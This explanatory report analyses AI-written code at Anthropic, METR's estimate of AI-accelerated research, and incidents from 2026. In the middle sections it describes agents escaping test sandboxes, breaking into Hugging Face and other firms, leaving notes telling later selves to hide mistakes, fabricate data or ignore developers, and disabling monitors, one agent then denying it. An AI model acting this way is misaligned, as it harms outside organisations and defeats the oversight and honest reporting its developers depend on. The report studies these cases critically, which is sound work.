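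The Claude Code team now turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer. According to paddo, the team adopts a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score on those tests. That should help the reviewer catch similar bugs, but it will probably do worse on new kinds of bug than on the tests.

### Fifty rounds in one night

An automated reviewer can also flag too many issues. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

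A loop between a reviewer and an agent that fixes what it finds ends only if the fixes create fewer new findings than they settle. If each fix leads to *r* new findings on average, one original finding requires

1 / (1 − *r*)

fixes in total. When *r* is 0.5, that is two fixes. When *r* is 0.98, it is 50, and when *r* is 1 or more, the loop never has to end.

InfoQ also reports that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. This makes a long loop more likely, because an old codebase has plenty of flaws for a reviewer to find, whatever the change does.

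The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo had no such limit, and reviewers kept finding bugs in how one of his pull requests handled refunds. Many were real, but he suspects that some came from the previous round's fixes.

### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo's main objection to Anthropic's process is that every automated reviewer in it is Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, adding more Claude reviewers won't help much.

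The effect can be large. If each review misses 30% of bugs and the reviews are independent, five reviews will all miss a given bug 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. But suppose Claude never notices a tenth of all bugs, and each review independently misses 22% of the rest. One review still misses about 30% overall, while five together miss about 10%, because none of them finds the bugs Claude never notices. That is roughly 40 times as many missed bugs as in the first case.

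The agents vote only on bugs that one of them has already reported, so voting removes false alarms but can't catch a bug they all missed.

paddo has some evidence that Claude's blind spots are real. When he had models redo changes from a real codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. He also looked through five weeks of his own logs for cases in which a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. There were 51 such reviews, and 29 of them found a serious bug. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. Another let one user read another user's files.

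These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Programmers had also added code between some of the reviews, so Claude may never have seen some of the bugs. Paddo also didn't run a second Claude review as a control. It might have found some of the same bugs, so he can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code again.

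Claude also checked the other models' findings and accepted about three-quarters of them. So it could recognise many of the bugs once another model had pointed them out, which suggests that part of its difficulty was noticing them. Some of the findings it rejected may have been real bugs that it still didn't understand.

Tests can have the same weakness. An agent that misunderstands what the export button should do may write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test that give agents better evidence:

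- An end-to-end test operates the whole program as a user would, by clicking the button and opening the file.
- A property test tries many inputs and checks a rule that should always hold, such as that exporting records and importing them again gives back the same records.
- A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

The differential test depends least on the agent's understanding, because the older version of the code supplies the expected answers. But it can't show whether the older version was right, and it is less useful for a new feature, which has no older version.

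### Whether Claude's code is as good as people's

In June Anthropic defined good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than people's in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, although they didn't all agree. Anthropic expected Claude's to be better within the year. The staff's comparisons are impressions, and the engineers may have known which code was Claude's. A fairer test would show them pairs of changes that do the same job and not tell them who wrote each one.

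From June to September, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that each change didn't become riskier as the team merged more code, but the total number of bad changes may not have fallen. For example, if a team went from 1,000 merges to 2,000 and its revert rate fell from 5% to 3%, its reverts would rise from 50 to 60. Some faults in September's changes may also not have been found by the time the team published its figures in mid-October. Anthropic also released better models over the summer, so the review process may not be the only reason the revert rate fell.

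A sprint in August also went well. Wang, Attard and G. (2026), in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, describe making about 3,000 changes with Claude's help. At the 75th percentile, the time before a user could type on a freshly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55, meaning three-quarters of page loads were at least that fast. There were no reported rollbacks, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*. If one change in 1,000 had needed a rollback, the chance of making 3,000 without any would have been about 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. But making software faster suits agents unusually well, because a computer can time every attempt. The engineers may also have fixed some faults with further changes instead of rollbacks.

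Programmers outside Anthropic report more trouble. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, lists chains of fixes that Claude made to his app in the months before March. In one, Claude fixed the order of messages in a live chat, then the scrolling, then the touch handling, then the iPhone layout. He thinks Claude was guessing at causes and releasing fixes without checking them, and that starting with a failing test would have ended each chain after one fix. This is one developer's experience with older models, but rework like this also inflates counts of merged changes.

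A wider survey had similar findings. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have sped up writing code, but that the main bottleneck is now debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging software and so benefits if people think debugging has become harder. The survey also records what people in the industry believe, which is weaker evidence than counting defects in comparable code written by people and by AI.

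### Code that nobody fully knows

The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase and that nobody needs to. The first claim is true of most large programs, which are too big for one person to know in full. But when people wrote all the code, each part usually had an author who had once understood it, and colleagues could ask that person. When Claude writes the code, the person who requested a change may never have known how it works.

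Wang says code review is for finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code across the team. Agents can take over most of the problem-finding, but then people no longer learn the code by reviewing it. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers and found that they used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the codebase. One employee quoted in the June paper described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

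The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, objects that if Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team needs a way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong. The commentator cites a case from the team's own post in which a model gave a neat answer to a reported problem but was wrong in a way that mattered to users.

An engineer can recognise a bad explanation of her own code even after forgetting how it works, but if she never knew, she has to run or read the code to check the explanation. Anthropic could measure how often Claude's explanations are wrong by having it explain parts of the codebase that some engineers still know well and asking those engineers to count the mistakes.

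## July to October 2026: AI agents that went past their limits

Walsh's November summary mentioned the 80% figure alongside a remark that agents were testing their safeguards, but didn't name any of the several incidents that had already occurred. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened the systems that monitor them. The incidents disclosed in July did more harm, but those disclosed in October are more relevant to AI-written code.

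### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI companies test how well a new model can attack computers to learn which safeguards it needs. They run these tests in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and said the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test.

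A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to train separately began leaving each other messages on an internal service. One team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't realise what was happening. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. By 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate, they also had full control of one of the company's research clusters.

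The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

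On 20 July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, then restored it with more monitoring. The model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes and Britain's AI safety institute described an agent that had faked identities to plant malicious software.

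The public list of such incidents is probably incomplete, because companies don't always report them. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

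### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April.

The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests, the connection was open, and Claude treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise. Three models were involved:

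| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
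| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised that the system was real and stopped |

Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but the comparison isn't fair because the three models faced different situations. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

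### The European Commission's questions

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies had already volunteered some documents, which the office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

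The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research, including tests of this kind. If they are right, the same exemption might apply to a model that a company uses only to write its own research software.

The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

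### Notes for a later version

Reuters reported on notes that advised future versions of an OpenAI model on getting around security. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) points out that it was unclear whether one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had written them.

In September OpenAI itself disclosed less dramatic notes written by its models, which Сизов (2026) describes in *OpenAI спіймав своїх моделей на тому, що вони залишали записки наступникам*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's job runs long, the program running it replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and the agent continues from that. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some agents wrote summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. One agent that couldn't find the historical data it needed for a financial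 spreadsheet wrote that it would probably have to make up plausible figures, and that it should disclose this only if asked.

The "successor" in these cases was the same agent, later in the same job. OpenAI says it has dealt with the behaviour. An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra also wrote in a summary that its later self should ignore messages from the developers, which is closer to what Reuters' sources described. Nobody has confirmed that either set of notes is the one Reuters heard about.

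### Coding agents and their monitors

The October incidents happened during everyday programming. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't class the two incidents among its most severe.

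An agent in a sandbox has to escape before it can affect anything important, but a coding agent already has access, because it can't repair software that it isn't allowed to change. At an AI company, that software includes the programs that train the next model, the tests that model has to pass and the systems that monitor it. Anthropic ran its security tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Claude couldn't have found the cause of the training crash from one of those machines.

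Even very rare faults matter when there are so many changes. At Anthropic's September rate of 30,000 changes a day, if one in a million weakened a monitor, it would happen about once every 33 days. Code review might catch most of these changes, but one that got through could make later misbehaviour harder to notice. A company can lower the risk by keeping its monitors where coding agents can't edit them.

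OpenAI's main monitor is a model that reads the reasoning an agent writes before acting and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Before July, it covered most of the company's internal coding agents but not the security tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight about that incident, so the system could do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

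By late August, OpenAI required this kind of monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Why agents cross limits

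The simplest explanation is that agents pursue a badly specified task in any way they can. OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face incident fit this well. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that appeared on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The agents seem to have looked for outside help mostly when they were stuck.

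A model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could also fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A model with a fixed aim of its own should be less sensitive to this change, unless it had learned to hide the aim in settings that looked like normal use. Anthropic similarly said it saw no evidence in any of its Claude runs that a model was pursuing its own goal.

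The bad specification can also be in the training, because reinforcement learning rewards cheats that the scoring program doesn't detect. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. A model trained this way might test its limits out of habit, even on a task with clear instructions, and rewriting the instructions for one test wouldn't change that habit.

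The other explanation is that agents show early signs of having their own aims. Some OpenAI agents dropped their assigned tasks and collected access and login details for the group, which they called a "swarm". The Astra agent's denial in October looks like an attempt to hide what it had done.

Both observations have more ordinary explanations. One agent in the swarm had stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. It seems to have been too ready to take orders, and other agents refused to join in. The Astra agent may not have noticed that the code it copied lacked a monitor. The Sol agent had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, so if the alerts went there, switching them off was too literal a way to obey. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

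Mowshowitz describes the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model as an early form of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining access, because those steps help with almost anything. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test may therefore collect passwords, so doing so isn't evidence of a deeper aim. He doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that if models keep trying to get around restrictions and keep getting better at it, catching them each time won't work for long.

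### What would tell the explanations apart

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give agents many coding jobs in which the monitor gets in the way, and many others in which it doesn't. If agents removed it in 2% of the first kind and almost never in the second, the task would explain the behaviour. If they removed it in 2% of both, they might be trying to avoid being watched or might just be careless. The researchers could then check how often the agents dropped a harmless component that is equally easy to lose. Carelessness would be an unlikely explanation only if the agents dropped the monitor more often than that component.

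Researchers could also watch what agents do after finishing a task, but this behavior is easy to misread. Many of the Hugging Face agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct answer because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. A researcher who didn't know this could conclude that the agents had an aim separate from the task.

Tests of this kind work less well on a model that can tell it is being tested. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of evaluations, so its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, while its bad behaviour is more informative. In a British test resembling the settings of the summer incidents, it wrote malicious code and tried to deceive people to solve its task. On current evidence, the summer incidents are better explained by models trying to complete their tasks than by models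 pursuing aims of their own. It is still unclear which explanation fits the October incidents.

### Faults that pass to successors

In its June paper, Anthropic warned that misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend), which is rare in today's models, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This could happen even if no model has its own aims. An agent trying to score well might weaken a test that the next model has to pass, and that model could then reach users with a fault the test would have caught.

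Faults can also pass between models without any change to the code. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) mentions research in which unwanted traits spread from one model to another through training data.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *r* of its jobs, and that each generation multiplies this share by *k*. After *n* generations the share is

*r* × *k*^*n*.

If *r* is one in 100,000, ten generations of doubling bring the share to about one in 100, while ten of halving bring it to about one in 100 million. The result therefore depends heavily on whether *k* is above or below one, which nobody knows. Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped after identifying its target as real, which suggests improvement, but Astra's behaviour in the British test suggests the opposite.

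Anthropic thinks a better outcome is possible, in which models are aligned enough to find safety methods that people haven't, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. It also says people may fail to build the tools needed to tell which outcome is more likely. A company could estimate *k* by running the same tests on every generation of models, but only if earlier models hadn't altered the tests.

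## November 2026: an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. METR was trying to measure the pace of improvement directly, which counts of merged code can't do. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for this kind of acceleration.

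### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on AI use, staff numbers, computing power and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor got access to those models, so they depended on Anthropic's own test results.

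METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic could refuse requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

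Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

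Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

### Putting models on one scale

The published part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark is little use for comparing models several years apart, because old models score close to zero on a hard one and new models score close to 100% on an easy one. The index avoids this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, both in the same units:

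expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program searches for the values that best match all the known scores.

Suppose *a* is 0.1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model at 160 should score 95% and 50%. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore raises the score by 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one.

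Benchmark scores show much more clearly which of two models is better than how much better it is. To say that progress doubled, METR has to assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Whether it does depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, which nobody knows. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9 times. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

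The scale is also least reliable for the newest models, because they get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. In the example, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 7. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore make a strong model look much better or worse than it is.

### Estimating a change in the trend

In its main analysis, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and gave the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. METR also described the result as two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

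A company makes only a few major models a year, so a small error in one score can change the slope a lot. Suppose only two models came after the change, half a year apart, and the second scored 14.5 points higher, a rate of 29 points a year. If each score is off by two points, in opposite directions, the true gap could be 10.5 or 18.5 points. The acceleration would be 1.4 or 2.5 times instead of 1.9.

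METR used more than two models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. But the interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not METR's choice of which models to include or the assumption about difficulty.

A sudden jump can also look like a faster trend. Anthropic might have made one big advance with Mythos Preview and then gone on improving at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's scores, suggests that the model may have used an unusually large amount of computing power. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend.

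Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone leave this possibility open. The unreleased models, which kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview, make it less likely. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. dprkay thinks there was both a jump at Mythos and a lasting acceleration, and finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the data quite well. If so, METR is right about the lasting acceleration but has somewhat overestimated it.

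The estimate falls further, to 1.4 times, when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR combined the benchmark results, the interviews and the redacted evidence into an overall estimate of about two, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. It set those limits by judgement rather than calculation, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central figure. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work could be slower.

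### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic was already using more computing power every year before October 2025. Steady growth in computing power contributes to steady progress, so it can explain an acceleration only if the growth itself sped up. METR had data on the computing power used for training and was confident that faster growth there was not the cause.

Staff growth is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

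METR judged that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast as before. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 1.7. METR's reasons for choosing 80% are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether 50% would have been nearly as reasonable.

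The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic didn't speed up in 2024, but it had a speed-up of similar size in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why that shouldn't be attributed to the same advance in training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

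nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company, which fits the objection. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time.

METR's data on computing power partly address this. METR had figures for each kind of training, so it should have noticed if Anthropic had sped up by increasing the computing power it used for reinforcement learning much faster than before. But Anthropic might have found a way to get more out of the same computing power, and those figures wouldn't show that. METR also agrees that causes other than AI were important at the start. The disagreement is about what sustains the faster pace now, and the evidence on that is mostly hidden.

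More data could settle what caused the change of pace. If it was a one-time improvement in training methods, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along roughly the same line. If it was AI's help, the line should get steeper as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. But Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which will make a small change in slope hard to see.

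### Why twofold progress fits with eightfold code

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic itself said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code but that the company's research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Both can be true because research requires more than code, and it is only one of the things that improve a model.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the second part. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more from the same amount. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress,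 the methods have to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace at which methods improve depends on the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour. With *L* as the labour uplift, and each source still supplying half of past progress, overall progress is

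(1 + √*L*) / 2

times as fast as before.

| Labour uplift | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2.0 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 8 times | 2.8 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

So even if Anthropic's staff did all their work, not just their coding, eight times as fast, the company's models would improve only about twice as fast. Anthropic said in June that the eightfold increase in code overstated the gain in productivity, which Amdahl's law would also suggest.

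This makes METR's result look surprisingly high. Kwa's July estimate of an uplift of about 2.5 times corresponds to overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Cotra first calculates that doubling progress takes a labour uplift of between 4 and 9 times, allowing for uncertainty. She then raises this to perhaps 10, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. She means an uplift in everything researchers do, the same demanding definition that Greenblatt used in Redwood Research's April post.

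Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now report an uplift of about 12 times. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR had earlier found that developers judge their own speed badly, which is another reason to give the figure little weight.

The uplift may have grown several times over between the spring and October, as Anthropic's models improved. Cotra's formula could also be too demanding, for example if AI helps researchers learn more from each experiment. Or the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks, or AI may be responsible for less of it. Forecasters had mostly expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding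 up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They have since changed their forecasts, mainly because of METR's report. If the speed-up is at the low end of METR's range, around 1.3 times, the figures are easy to reconcile.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research and development in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that.

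The other way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of progress across models in one year. That pace must be double both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

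Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, since progress had doubled and AI was probably the main reason. The policy requires only that AI be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so her argument doesn't depend on AI having doubled progress by itself. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though the details are redacted.

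The estimate's weak point is its baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it said may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy, however, uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year rather than 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times the baseline. Because the estimate is so close to two, a difference of that size determines the result.

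Anthropic had been close to a twofold speedup for months. In its public August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

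METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR still thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the argument in Anthropic's previous risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

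Anthropic's public position then changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it. On 9 November it said that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the filing, it said it had determined that the threshold was met.

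The last two statements can both be true, because Anthropic based its determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It didn't say that any existing model had crossed the line. Using expectations makes sense for an early warning, since an acceleration shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is done. But Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw. Outsiders therefore can't check the determination, and it doesn't confirm METR's estimate of two for October.

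### What meeting the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring and more reporting. Zinner lists the company's plans:

- Anthropic aims to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything".
- It plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, including by examining their internal workings.
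- It wants its own search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them.
- It will describe its progress in risk reports, which outside reviewers can examine.

Anthropic had already met the third aim, at least in part. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the work on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties for its biological weapons safeguards. This work helps against people who misuse Claude, but does much less about the risk that agents weaken the code and tests used to build the next model. "Eyes on everything" addresses that risk more directly.

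None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop or slow its research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. In the 2 November filing, it said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was considering adding protections for human control to the policy. After the determination on 10 November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

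## The dispute over self-improvement and the proposals to slow it

People who cite the 80% figure as a warning usually have a longer argument in mind, in which AI-written code is only the first step:

1. AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company.
2. This lets the company's researchers get much more done.
3. The extra research makes the models improve faster.
4. Better models take over the rest of the research, including the choice of what to try.
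5. Each improvement speeds up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement.
6. Models therefore become far more capable than people, too quickly for anyone to understand or control them.

The 80% figure supports the first premise for the code merged at one company, but it is only weak evidence for the second. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is better evidence for the second and third. In the 2026 research tests, models hadn't reached the fourth step, and nobody has measured the fifth.

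Some of the danger remains even if the later premises are false. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes the risks that people will understand less of the research and have less time to react to the results. Both risks grow as automation increases, even if it never becomes complete.

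### When a feedback loop speeds up

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the fifth premise. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months however many there are. If each instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the second takes 14.4 months and the tenth takes more than five years.

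If *q* is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before, then *n* doublings take

12 × (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*)

months, or simply 12*n* months when *q* is exactly 1.

| *q* | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 months | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 49 months | 78 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 89 months | 312 months |

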